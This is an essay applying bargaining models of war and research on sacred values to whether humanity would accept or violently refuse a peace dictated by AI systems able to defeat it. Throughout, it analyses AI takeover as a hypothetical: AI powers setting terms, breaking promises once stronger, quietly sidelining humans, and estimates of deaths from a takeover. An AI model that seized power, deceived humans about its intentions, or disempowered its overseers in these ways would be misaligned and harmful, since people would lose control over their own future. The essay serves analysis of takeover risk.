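# Would humans refuse a subordinate peace with AI? Sacred values, indivisible issues and the risk of violence

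## The question and the bargaining model behind it

Wars destroy things that both sides want, so political scientists have long asked why governments fight instead of negotiating a division that would spare everyone the losses. Their usual tool is the bargaining model of war, in which wars happen because two parties fail to reach a deal or cannot trust each other to keep one. Writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the model to a hypothetical conflict between humanity and AI systems strong enough to defeat it. If conquest would destroy or use up anything those systems value, they should prefer to offer humans terms. The terms might well be poor. Humans could keep their lives and a decent income but lose the final say over Earth and their own future. Such a peace would be a subordinate settlement.

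In April 2024, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, and Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, argued about such a peace in the comments under Leong (2024), *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. That forum post shares a paper in which the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett objected that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures. In one, humans receive less than 1% of world income but live well in absolute terms, and the AIs generally treat them well. In the other, humans stay poor and oppressed permanently. Barnett thought the first future acceptable and more or less the default, because war is usually costlier and riskier than trade for parties who can talk to each other, whatever they value. Most people he had asked expected genetically enhanced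 humans, or digital copies of human minds, to trade with ordinary humans because they would share values. Barnett thought they would trade because fighting is costly, and that this cost would restrain an AI with alien goals just as well.

Dai replied that people refuse any settlement worse than what they think they could win by fighting. If the AI side puts its chance of victory at 99% and humans put theirs at 50%, each will demand more than the other will grant. Humans can calibrate such guesses about each other from centuries of war, but they have never fought a war with AI. Dai thought mistrust was an even likelier cause of war, because humans could not know whether the AIs would dispossess them later, after growing stronger still. Barnett conceded that human irrationality could plausibly start a war, by which he meant a chance above 10%, but denied that this was the default. He pointed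 out that humans are already irrational and that most of them live in peace.

Dai's two reasons concern beliefs about the odds and about the other side's honesty. Humans might also judge the odds correctly, believe the promise, and refuse anyway, because they will not give up control over their own world no matter what they are offered.

### The model

The standard statement of the model is Fearon (1995), *Rationalist Explanations for War*. It starts from the idea that every war is wasteful in hindsight, because the two sides could have agreed beforehand to whatever division the fighting produced and avoided the deaths and expense.

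In the bargaining model, two states, A and B, dispute a good of size 1, such as a stretch of territory. A division gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything otherwise. Fighting costs A c_A and B c_B, win or lose. War is therefore a costly lottery, worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B on average.

A prefers peace whenever its share x is larger than p − c_A. B prefers peace whenever 1 − x is larger than 1 − p − c_B, or equivalently when x is smaller than p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any division between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width c_A + c_B, which is the total value the war would destroy and a deal lets the two sides share.

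Fearon illustrates this with $100. Two players can split the money any way they agree on. Either can instead start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. The expected value of war is 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 for each player, so neither should accept less than $30. Every whole-dollar split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 leaves both better off than fighting.

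The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side prefers a gamble to a sure share of equal expected value, and that the good can be divided into shares of any size. It also assumes that the costs of fighting are positive, though Fearon notes in passing an exception for states that enjoy fighting "for its own sake". Costs are measured relative to how much each side values the prize, so the same casualties count as a smaller cost to a state that badly wants a territory than to one that hardly cares. Strong desire therefore narrows the bargaining range but does not eliminate it.

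The model does not require the two sides to be equally powerful. Suppose, for illustration, that AI powers would defeat humanity with 99% probability and would lose 2% of the disputed good in the war. They will then accept any deal that gives them more than 97%. Humans can get at most 3%, which is their 1% chance of winning plus the 2% that AI powers would lose by fighting. If humans would lose the equivalent of 5% by fighting, war is worth less than nothing to them, and in the model they should accept any share they are offered. Barnett describes a future like this, in which both sides prefer peace to war but one side sets almost all the terms.

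Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out what this could mean for human living standards. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which can be less than it had before the two met. In Mohseni's model, an AI that no longer needs human labour and does not care about humans has a reason to leave them as well off as before AI only if the share of resources this takes is smaller than the fraction of its output that they could destroy. If new technology makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, humans need a tenth of the total to be as well off as before, so they must be able to threaten more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. Mohseni assumes, and does not derive, that this threat shrinks as AI grows more capable. If that is right, humans who wait will face worse offers.

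### Why bargaining fails

Wars happen, so something must keep parties from finding or accepting the deals in the bargaining range. Fearon allows three explanations consistent with leaders being rational.

One is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to bluff, so talking may not settle who would win. With Dai's numbers in the $100 example, an AI side that expects to win 99% of the time wants at least $79, and humans who expect to win half the time want at least $30. Together they demand $109, more than the $100 available. By Fearon's standard, though, humans who merely overrate themselves are making a mistake. Their optimism is rational only if they know something the AIs don't, or don't know something the AIs have reason to hide.

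A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer a deal to war but at least one cannot be trusted to keep it. In the classic case, power is shifting between two states. The rising state can promise to keep today's terms forever, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is stronger, so the declining state may fight while it still has a chance. Humans facing AI systems that improve every year would be the declining party, which was Dai's second worry. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website ifanyonebuildsit.com, goes further, arguing that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to honour a bargain it made when it was weaker. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, expects both information failures and commitment problems to be especially likely between humans and AIs.

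The remaining explanation is issue indivisibility, which means that the disputed thing cannot be shared, or people believe it cannot be. For example, only one prince can sit on a throne. If the only possible outcomes are "all to A" and "all to B", both may fall outside the bargaining range. Fearon finds this the least convincing of the three explanations, because states can usually add a side payment (money, goods or a concession on another matter) to make a settlement acceptable, and can even take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery. Theorists still dispute whether indivisibility can explain a war by itself.

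### What humans might refuse to sell

A sacred value, which some psychologists call a protected value, is one its holder refuses to trade for any amount of material goods. Such a value can disrupt the model in two ways. The holder may consider the disputed thing worthless once divided, which makes it indivisible in practice and side payments useless. Or the holder may value refusal itself, whatever its chance of success. In the algebra, this value of resisting is subtracted from the cost of war.

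Which of the two is at work matters a great deal when the odds are bad. Suppose humans care only about undivided control of Earth and count any smaller share as worthless. If control is worth $100 to them, fighting costs $20 and their chance of winning is 1%, then war is worth −$19 and giving in is worth zero. They give in, even though they hold the stake to be indivisible. At these odds, they would fight only if resisting were worth more than $19 to them apart from any hope of winning. A sacred value that only requires turning down bribes would not produce a war here, but one that includes a duty to resist could.

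Humans might hold at least three different things to be non-negotiable, and arguments about AI often conflate them. One is sovereignty over Earth, the authority to decide what happens on its land and seas. Humanity has never exercised this authority as a single body. States divide it among themselves and have long traded pieces of it. Fearon's examples include the American purchases of Louisiana and Alaska, though he notes that nationalism has made such deals much harder. An AI power could in principle leave humans some territory.

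Control of the future is harder to divide. It means that humans continue to choose what becomes of them. A right to be consulted is worth little if the other side can ignore the answer, and a loss of control might be permanent. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a manifesto with more than 900 individual signatories, opposes AI development that would "irreversibly limit our agency over our future".

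Survival of the species is different again, because the other side may give up very little by granting it. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive through a vast industrial expansion would take well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. It also puts the chance of human extinction after a takeover at around 25%, with about half of all living people dying on average. The author calls these low-effort guesses. They cover takeovers in which AIs seize power rather than gain it through deals with humans that they largely honour, so they give at least a rough indication of what humans would risk without a settlement.

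In a subordinate settlement, humans would give up sovereignty and control but might protect their survival. Someone who holds all three sacred cannot treat the offer as a simple bribe, because refusing it also puts a sacred value at risk. Psychologists call a choice between two sacred values a tragic trade-off, and people may respond to it quite differently than to an offer of cash.

### Four claims

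The prediction that humans would answer a subordinate settlement with violence rests on a chain of four claims, any of which could fail.

The argument begins with the claim that people really hold these values as sacred. Public statements do sound that way. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, invoked the Book of Genesis in November 2026 to argue that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents", as reported by Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has the heading "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", in a post quoted by Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. But such statements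 are easy to make, and not everyone makes them. According to Mills, some Anthropic employees believe that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The declaration's backers also publish a poll of 1,004 likely American voters, of whom 80% chose human control with strong oversight and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Respondents were weighing control against speed, so the poll doesn't measure whether they would risk their lives to keep control.

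The next claim is that people who hold these values as sacred would refuse the offer. They might, but they might also accept under protest, because survival is sacred to them too or because they see no hope.

Refusal would then lead to war only if it turned into violence. A government can reject terms without using force, and a population can for generations obey an authority it considers illegitimate. It is also unclear who would fight whom. Barnett doubted that a war would simply set humans against AIs. De Garis's *The Artilect War* forecast a war that would kill billions, but between two camps of humans who disagreed about whether to build godlike machines.

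Finally, AI powers would have to make an open offer. The philosopher Will MacAskill has suggested that a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, might prefer a deal with humans to a takeover attempt, an idea discussed in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* Under that proposal, humans would offer the AI money or computing power while they still have something to withhold. A much stronger AI might see no reason to negotiate, since doing so would warn humans of its intentions.

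In quiet sidelining, AI systems take over decisions and resources without killing or fighting humans. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and co-authors, whose work Mohseni summarises, argue that states and economies have served human interests partly because they depended on human labour and thinking, and that automation removes this dependence. Firms and ministries would hand over one task after another, each for sensible reasons, and humans could end up with Barnett's 1% of world income without anyone having asked them to accept it.

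## What bargaining theory says about things that cannot be shared

People who say that human control of Earth is not for sale are describing what bargaining theory calls an indivisible issue. Most theorists of war give such claims little weight. Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility*, a teaching page, summarizes the usual view that indivisibility explains war "in theory but not in practice".

### Fearon's doubts

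Fearon accepts that, in principle, rational players who know the odds can go to war over something indivisible. In the earlier example, two players can split $100 or fight over it, and fighting is worth $30 on average to each. If the $100 is a single banknote that nobody can change, a peaceful settlement leaves one player with nothing, so that player does better to fight.

He doubts that real disputes look like this, because rivals can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. The player who keeps the banknote can pay the other player $50, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it. States also usually disagree about several issues at once, so a state can concede on one in return for a gain on another.

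Some of these remedies are odd, as Fearon's own example shows. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. The candidates could in principle have alternated, with "three years for the Hapsburg and one for the Hohenzollern", but Fearon supposes that nobody thought to propose it. Alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that no government could have defended the arrangement at home. His concession about nationalism and land is similar, and he illustrates it by contrasting the Congress of Vienna with the negotiations after the First World War. Many of the issues that lead to war may therefore be "effectively indivisible", but Fearon attributes this to domestic politics rather than to the nature of the issues.

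For humans facing an AI power, that concession may matter more than the doubts. If voters would throw out any government that signed away sovereignty, a government would refuse the AI's terms just as it would if sovereignty itself were indivisible, although voters can change their minds. Fearon leaves domestic politics aside because he wants to know whether war could occur between states that each act as one rational decision-maker, and humanity is far from acting as one.

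Negotiators tried something close to his remedy in July 2000, when Israeli and Palestinian leaders met at Camp David under American mediation. *Jerusalem and the Illusion of Israeli Sovereignty* (Dumper, 2000) reports that the Israelis and Americans offered the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, more than he had expected on settlements, refugees and borders, hoping that he would accept overall Israeli sovereignty in Jerusalem. Arafat did not accept it. *Peace Talks on Jerusalem* (2019), by the Israeli security think tank INSS, collects the participants' explanations. The Israeli negotiator Amnon Shahak said that only the Temple Mount, an Old City compound sacred to both Jews and Muslims and known to Muslims as the Haram al-Sharif, was holding up an agreement. Bill Clinton wrote in his memoirs that the two sides differed little over how to administer Jerusalem and that the dispute was about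 sovereignty alone.

In these accounts, Israelis and Americans blame Arafat. Dumper thought the Israeli concessions on Jerusalem "illusory" given conditions on the ground, so Arafat may have turned down a bad bargain. Still, if Clinton is right, the parties could share the running of the city but not the title to it.

### Powell's lottery

The political scientist Robert Powell goes further than Fearon in rejecting indivisibility as an explanation for war. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), he argues with a short proof that it cannot explain a war even in theory.

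If a territory is indivisible, either A or B must have all of it. War is one way to decide who gets it. A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, and the fighting destroys a fraction d of the territory's value. On average, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.

Suppose instead that the two sides draw lots at the same odds, and the winner gets the whole territory undamaged. The draw is worth p to A and 1 − p to B. Since d is greater than zero, both sides do better than they would by fighting, even though the territory is not divided. For example, if A would win 70% of the time and war would destroy a fifth of the territory, fighting is worth 0.56 to A and 0.24 to B, while the lottery is worth 0.7 and 0.3.

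The argument holds however complicated the war is, as long as both sides know the odds. The war has some probability of ending in A's favour and some probability of ending in B's, and both sides suffer losses in fighting it. A lottery with the same probabilities and no losses is better for both. Powell notes that the same reasoning covers leaders who enjoy gambling and sides that would gain by striking first.

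States cannot reach such agreements because the loser would have no reason to honour the draw. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute will prefer arbitration to a lawsuit if their chances are about the same in each, since arbitration is cheaper, but only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards anyway. No court could hold a losing state to the result. Powell therefore reclassifies indivisibility as a commitment problem, which reduces Fearon's three explanations to two.

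He also works out how large a commitment problem has to be to cause a war. If power is shifting and the declining side cares about the future nearly as much as the present, it will prefer to fight now when the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the fraction of the prize that survives a war, exceeds the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the chance of winning has to fall by more than 25 percentage points. Humans who expected their odds against AI to drop from 40% to 10% would have this reason to fight. Humans whose odds were 1% would not, because they could lose only one more percentage point. So the danger of a preventive war by humans is greatest before AI systems become dominant, and a subordinate settlement that comes late would face less of this problem.

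Better information need not prevent war, either. In the standard models, a state that knows exactly what its rival wants will always prefer to make the necessary concessions, however large, because it gives up no more than the rival could expect to win by force and both sides avoid the destruction of war. In 1939, by contrast, the British government became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew surer of his aims. Days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way to accommodate him. Powell offers this as evidence that some adversaries would fight even if they understood each other perfectly.

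### Holy places and homelands

A lottery for the Temple Mount would satisfy Powell's mathematics, but the political scientist Ron Hassner explains why believers would find it monstrous. *War on Sacred Grounds* (Hassner 2009) compares a shrine to the baby in the judgment of Solomon, which two women claim and which would be worthless to both if divided. Believers consider an attempt to divide a shrine or change its status a sacrilege that destroys what made the place valuable.

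In Hassner's cases of failure, mostly from India and Israel, authorities tried sensible compromises, such as keeping one group out, closing the shrine to prayer, giving each group its own hours, or putting up barriers between them. At Ayodhya in northern India, where Hindus and Muslims both claimed the site of a mosque, the two sides never reached a settlement and the mosque was destroyed in 1992. In his successful cases, clerics helped find the solution. After Israel captured the Temple Mount in 1967, its commanders worked out arrangements with Jewish and Muslim clerics. When rebels seized the holiest site in Islam, at Mecca, in 1979, Saudi clerics found a legal argument that allowed soldiers to use firearms in a sanctuary where fighting is forbidden. The clerics used their authority to say what the shrine's holiness required, without dividing it. Hassner finds that solutions failed where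 politicians left the clerics out.

Human sovereignty has no obvious equivalent of the clerics, because no one has recognised authority to rule that humanity remains sovereign in the sense that matters while an AI power makes the important decisions.

The anthropologist Glenn Bowman, who has spent decades studying holy places shared by different faiths, describes an Orthodox monastery near Kicevo, in Macedonia, that Muslims visit for healing (*Shared Shrines and the Discourse of Clashing Civilisations*, 2019). They light candles and leave gifts as the Christians do, but they do not cross themselves or kiss the icons, and they pray silently in their own way. The local imam told Bowman that he could deal with Muslim demons but sent people troubled by Christian ones to the church. Such arrangements do break down, and Bowman blames nationalist politics and state power more than ancient hatred.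 As at Camp David, use is easier to share than ownership, and sharing is possible in Kicevo at least partly because the Muslim visitors are not claiming the building.

Sosis, another anthropologist, argues in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that land is more flexible than shrines, because a shrine has walls while a holy land is mostly an idea, and believers can keep the idea whole while giving up some of the territory. From 1972 Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, but they transferred its governance to the Palestinians in 1993 and dismantled the Israeli settlements there in 2005. Sosis adds that most people who vow to die for sacred land do not act on it. If he is right, "sovereignty over Earth" should be even easier to reinterpret, since it has no agreed boundaries and no one has ever exercised it.

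The closest thing to a test of whether indivisibility causes war is evidence about homelands. Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, argues that violence is likely when a minority demands sovereignty over the land it lives on and the state regards that land as indivisible. If either condition is missing, the two sides can make a deal. In her account, groups demand sovereignty when they form a majority in a region, especially one they consider their homeland, because independence then looks feasible and legitimate. States refuse when they fear that one secession will encourage others.

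She compares two republics that both sought more independence from Moscow after 1991. In Tatarstan, Tatars made up 48.5% of the population and Russians 43.2%, and about two-thirds of all Tatars lived outside the republic. Its leader bargained over taxes and oil revenue, and signed a treaty with Russia in February 1994. About 715,000 of Chechnya's roughly one million people were Chechens. Soviet leaders had deported most of the nation in 1944, and more than a quarter of the deportees died. The Chechen leader, Dzhokhar Dudayev, rejected proposals that put economic stability ahead of political freedom. In August 1994 he offered to resign if Moscow and the rest of the world would recognise Chechnya's independence, so he was willing to give up his office but not independence. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, later wrote that losing Chechnya would have been "the beginning of the collapse of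 the country". Russian troops entered Chechnya in December 1994.

Toft also responds to the argument that side payments solve the problem. The Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens were all offered side payments and refused them. Saying that an issue becomes divisible once someone pays enough only replaces the question of why people see it as indivisible with the question of why some won't take the money.

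Her statistics also support this, though less strongly. Among 207 ethnic groups already in some dispute with their state, those that formed a regional majority averaged 2.78 on a scale of rebellion from 0 (none) to 7 (protracted civil war). Groups concentrated in one region but outnumbered there averaged about 1.2, and dispersed and urban groups scored below 1. Resource-rich regions saw slightly less violence than resource-poor ones, which is hard to explain if people fight for material gain. But settlement patterns account for only 17% of the variation, and a regional majority is also better placed to fight, so these results don't show whether such groups rebel out of conviction or because they have the opportunity.

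That last point limits how far the Chechen case applies to AI. The Chechens had a legitimate claim in their own eyes and some capacity to fight for it, while in Toft's account the Tatars had neither. Humans facing a much stronger AI would have a claim but lack the capacity to fight for it. Her theory also requires a state that refuses to give up territory. An AI power that dealt with nearly 200 human governments might worry about precedent, as Moscow did, or it might not care which of them called themselves independent.

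### Talking oneself into a corner

People sometimes claim that a thing is indivisible to gain an advantage in negotiations. Suppose that each player dividing the $100 can publicly swear never to accept less than $60, and that breaking the promise would cost $40 in lost support at home. If only one player swears, that player gets $60, because the other will take $40 rather than fight for $30. If both swear, an even split is worth only $10 to each after the penalty, so they fight. Their promises made the money indivisible, although neither player began with a sacred value.

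*Uncommon Ground* (2006), by the political scientist Stacie Goddard, offers a subtler version of this idea. It looks at places such as Jerusalem, Ireland, Kosovo and Kashmir and argues that territory comes to look indivisible because of how the parties justify their claims while they negotiate. They choose justifications to win an advantage, but a justification that appeals to some listeners alienates others, and a leader can end up tied to supporters who will not recognise any claim by the other side. Goddard's later book calls indivisibility a "contingent outcome" (quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond*, 2009) and so denies that the land itself made it inevitable.

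Toft argues, in a passage quoted by Sosis, that an issue people believe to be indivisible behaves like one that really is, unless they can easily undo what they have constructed. In her view, how the belief arose therefore makes little practical difference. She and Goddard differ most over what can be done beforehand. If Goddard is right, the language that governments, churches and companies use about human control now, before there is anyone to bargain with, could affect how much room they have later. For example, a leader might first call control non-negotiable to win an election, then find it hard to compromise after ten years of repeating it.

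### When money cannot buy the good

*On the Resolution of Conflicts Over Sacred Goods* (Eswaran and Neary, 2018) presents a formal model of two groups disputing something like ancestral land. The land can be divided, but neither group will take money for its share. Before they can negotiate, each group must put effort into softening its own people's attitudes, for example by campaigning for an apology or for recognition of the other side's claim. If either group declines, they fight over the land.

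When the two groups have equal bargaining power, negotiation gives each the same share of the land that fighting would have given it, without the losses of fighting. When their power is unequal, the weaker side can expect only a little from a settlement, so it has little reason to accept the political damage of softening its own people's stance. Because both sides must make such gestures, its reluctance is enough to prevent talks. Eswaran and Neary point out that one would expect the opposite in a dispute over ordinary goods. They also find that negotiation depends on both sides trusting that the arbitrator isn't strongly biased against them.

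Both results make a subordinate peace look less likely, because the two sides would be about as unequal in strength as they could be and a neutral arbitrator would be hard to find. But the model assumes, without testing it, that money cannot help. Experiments among people living in conflicts provide evidence on whether people really behave that way. Even if negotiation fails, the war need not be long, because a side with almost no chance of winning may put very little effort into fighting.

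### Putting sacred values into the model

One can add sacred values to the bargaining model to see their effect. Suppose that humans and an AI power dispute Earth's resources, which are worth 1 to each of them. Humans gain a further V if they stay sovereign, and R from the act of resisting, whether they win or lose. The AI wins a war with probability p, and fighting reduces the AI's payoff by c_A and humans' by c_H. Nobody has measured V or R for humanity, and the numbers here are invented.

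If they fight, humans win the resources and keep their sovereignty with probability 1 − p. War is therefore worth (1 − p)(1 + V) − c_H + R to them. It is worth p − c_A to the AI, so the largest share of resources the AI will concede is 1 − p + c_A. In a subordinate settlement humans receive a share like this and lose V. No such settlement can satisfy both sides when

(1 − p)V + R > c_A + c_H.

In this condition, V is multiplied by the humans' chance of winning, so it matters less as the AI grows stronger, while R is not multiplied by anything. In the table, both costs are 0.2 and V is 5, which means humans value sovereignty five times as much as all the resources on Earth.

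| AI's chance of winning (p) | Value of resisting (R) | War is worth to humans | Most the AI will concede | Subordinate settlement possible? | Lottery at war's odds is worth to humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | No | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.21 | Yes | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.21 | No | 0.06 |

When the AI has a 90% chance of winning, the humans refuse, because they have a one-in-ten chance of something they value enormously and the AI will not offer enough to make up for it. At 99%, the same people, equally attached to sovereignty, give in, because war is now worth less than nothing to them and they would accept any share. With nothing else changed, V would have to exceed 40 for them to refuse at these odds, and 400 at 99.9%.

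For some people V may have no limit, and any chance above zero would then be enough. In a footnote, Eswaran and Neary describe people who would hold on to a value "even to the point of extinction". They think such people are exceptional and that most of us make some trade-off without admitting it, through the losses we are willing to accept in conflict.

In the third row, humans again refuse even when the AI has a 99% chance of winning, because resisting is itself worth 0.5 to them, more than the 0.4 that the two sides together would lose by fighting. So predicting war against a vastly stronger AI requires either an enormous V or a fairly modest R. Evidence that people value sovereignty highly does not show which of the two they have.

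The last column shows Powell's lottery, in which the sides draw lots for the whole planet, sovereignty included, at the odds of war. In the first two rows, both humans and the AI do better with the lottery than with war. This holds whatever the size of V, because the lottery offers the same chance of sovereignty as war without the destruction. The lottery fails in the third row, where a 1% chance of winning everything is worth 0.06 to humans and fighting is worth 0.36. The proof assumes that fighting is itself a net loss, which is not true for people whose R exceeds c_H.

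Even then the AI could offer better odds. Humans value the whole prize at 6 and the AI values it at 1, so each percentage point the AI gives up lowers its expected value by 0.01 and raises the humans' by 0.06. These humans would prefer any chance above 6% to fighting, and the AI could offer up to 21% before it preferred war. In general, a lottery tilted towards humans can work until R reaches c_H + c_A(1 + V), which is 1.4 with these numbers. People who feel a duty to resist might still refuse the lottery and see it as another way of putting their planet up for sale.

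The draw also works only if the loser honours the result. An AI that lost would be left with nothing, while fighting would still be worth 0.79 to it at 99% odds. Humans would need to believe that an AI able to take the planet would give it up because it lost a draw. Humans might not honour the result either. In the first row, losing the draw leaves them with nothing, while fighting is still worth 0.40 to them.

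At Camp David both sides wanted the title to the same place. An AI power might want energy, minerals and room to build, and care little about who is formally sovereign. A simpler deal may then be possible, in which humans keep the title and the AI takes most of the resources. Humans keep V in peace, and a settlement exists whenever R is no greater than pV + c_A + c_H. The more humans care about sovereignty, the easier it now is to reach a settlement, instead of harder. With V at 5 and p at 0.99, R would have to exceed 5.35 to cause a war.

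This works only if humans value the title. Unless the AI had to obey human decisions, which would be a large concession, it would be offering only symbols such as a flag and a parliament. On these numbers, the humans in the third row, who would otherwise fight, would settle if the title were worth only 3% of real sovereignty to them and the AI also conceded its full 0.21 of the resources. But some people would value an empty title at nothing, and others might take it as an insult, which would raise R.

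## Laboratory experiments on values people say they will not trade

Eswaran and Neary assume that money cannot buy a sacred good. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1990s, mostly by asking volunteers what they would never allow at any price and then trying to change their minds.

### Recognising a protected value

The standard test is a multiple-choice question about some harm, such as cutting down an old-growth forest. People can answer that they do not oppose it, that it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or that it is unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". Anyone who picks the last answer counts as holding a protected value on that issue. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues report in *Attending to Moral Values* that about a third of Northwestern University students give that answer about abortion.

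Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that these people follow a rule about their own actions rather than add up results. People with a protected value for species may say that destroying one species is as bad as destroying a hundred, which psychologists call quantity insensitivity. Following a rule would explain this answer, since a single act breaks the rule either way. It would also explain why people with a protected value for forests tend to say that they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if another buyer would take the shares at once and no tree would be saved.

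In 1996 Lim and Baron ran similar tests on 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States, who each judged 20 actions. The students ruled out the action absolutely in 55% of their answers, with no significant difference between countries, although they disagreed about which actions to rule out. Among students who opposed an action but would allow it for a large enough benefit, 50% said it was worse if twice as many people did it. Only 36% of those who ruled it out absolutely said so, even though they felt more strongly and were angrier about it.

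Two other answers bear on how people might treat an AI power's offer. Among students with a protected value, 83% agreed that people have an obligation to try to stop the action, compared with 58% of its ordinary opponents. This is the closest these surveys come to measuring how much people value resisting, but "try to stop" could mean signing a petition. And 85% thought that anyone who claimed the action was necessary was just looking out for their own interests. A politician who recommended a subordinate settlement might face the same suspicion.

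Protected values also seem to forbid doing harm more strongly than allowing it. In one scenario, opening a dam would wipe out two species of fish and save twenty others. Many people with a protected value for species would leave the dam shut. If people treat control over the future the same way, those who would never sign a subordinate settlement might still let humans be quietly sidelined, because that can happen without anyone signing anything.

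The evidence on this point conflicts, though. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, Tanner and Medin gave people environmental scenarios. Those with protected values preferred to act, and they more often saw the value as a duty to do something than as a ban. In the bargaining model, a duty to resist, more than a ban on selling, can lead people to fight at hopeless odds.

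### Johnny's liver

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock studies what happens when somebody proposes a forbidden trade. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) argue that communities forbid even comparing a sacred value with money. On this view, a person fails as a friend just by working out what a friendship is worth in dollars.

Their first experiment used 127 students recruited from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones, including votes, human organs and adoption rights for orphans. On a 7-point scale of moral outrage, the taboo purchases averaged 4.48 and the ordinary ones 2.68. Liberals, conservatives and Marxists all objected to the taboo purchases. The libertarians, of whom there were only 12, hardly minded them.

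Tetlock and colleagues also predicted that thinking about a taboo trade would make people feel tainted and want to make up for it, which they call moral cleansing. They asked the students whether they would help campaign against an invented ballot measure to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives who had just read the list of taboo trades were about one point more willing to help, on a 7-point scale, than those who answered before reading it. They may have felt tainted, but Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the list may instead have made the threat of legalisation seem more real.

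The second experiment compared a taboo trade-off with a tragic one. Its 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital manager who could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, there was only one liver, and a six-year-old boy needed it just as badly. Some participants read that Robert decided quickly and easily, others that he agonised over the decision. Participants then rated him, and Tetlock and colleagues combined the ratings into a 7-point outrage score.

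| Choice Robert faced | Saved Johnny | Chose the alternative | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johnny or $1 million (taboo) | 2.45 | 5.41 | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or another boy (tragic) | 3.72 | 3.81 | 4.37 | 3.18 |

In the taboo version, people were far angrier if Robert kept the money, and angrier still if he thought about it for a long time. Even when he saved Johnny, they were more outraged if he agonised over the decision (3.43) than if he decided at once (1.51). In the tragic version, which boy he saved made almost no difference, and people thought better of him if he took his time.

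So how people react to a subordinate settlement could depend on which kind of choice they think it is. If AI powers offered humanity great wealth in return for control, a government that spent six months studying the offer would look corrupt even if it then refused. Taking six months would look responsible if the choice were between submitting and dying out, and neither accepting nor refusing would be clearly shameful.

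An AI power that made humans choose between submission and death, however, would have created the dilemma itself, whereas nobody in Johnny's story caused the shortage of livers. People might see the AI's offer as extortion and resist it for that reason. Tetlock and colleagues measured anger at the person who had to choose, and nobody in their scenarios had forced the choice.

Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, found that a sacred value can make a taboo trade-off unpleasant but easy, because the answer is no, while a tragic trade-off is both unpleasant and hard. Refusing a bribe therefore takes little thought, but a real threat to survival would probably make people argue with themselves and with each other.

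### How far the values bend

People who say they would never trade a value can often think of an exception. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) interviewed 50 students about 13 actions, such as building a dam that threatens fish with extinction. The students called the actions unacceptable however large the benefit 57% of the time. When the interviewer asked them to think of a benefit that would justify the action, they could for about half of these answers, but they changed only about 10% of their original refusals.

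A later experiment with 63 people had more effect. Protected values fell from 48% to 34% on issues where Baron and Leshner asked participants for counterexamples, and stayed the same on the others. Apparently people did not look for exceptions unless asked. Baron and Leshner concluded that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That seems to overstate the results, since about 70% of the protected values remained after the challenge. They suspected that combining several kinds of challenge could shift most of them, but did not test this.

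Their experiment on conflicts between protected values is closer to a submit-or-die-out offer. They asked 52 people to imagine being president of the United States and having to cut one of two programmes, for example famine relief in Africa or the enforcement of civil rights laws. Participants chose one to cut about as often when both programmes were protected values for them as when neither was. In about two-thirds of the conflicts between protected values, they called neither cut immoral. In 23% of those conflicts, though, they said that such choices "can always be avoided", compared with 12% for ordinary values.

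That answer might be the most dangerous one in a real confrontation. People who hold both survival and sovereignty sacred could decide that the two don't conflict, because the AI must be bluffing or because human ingenuity will find a third way. They would then refuse the settlement without ever choosing to risk extinction. Wishful thinking would be one of the causes of the misjudged odds that worry Dai.

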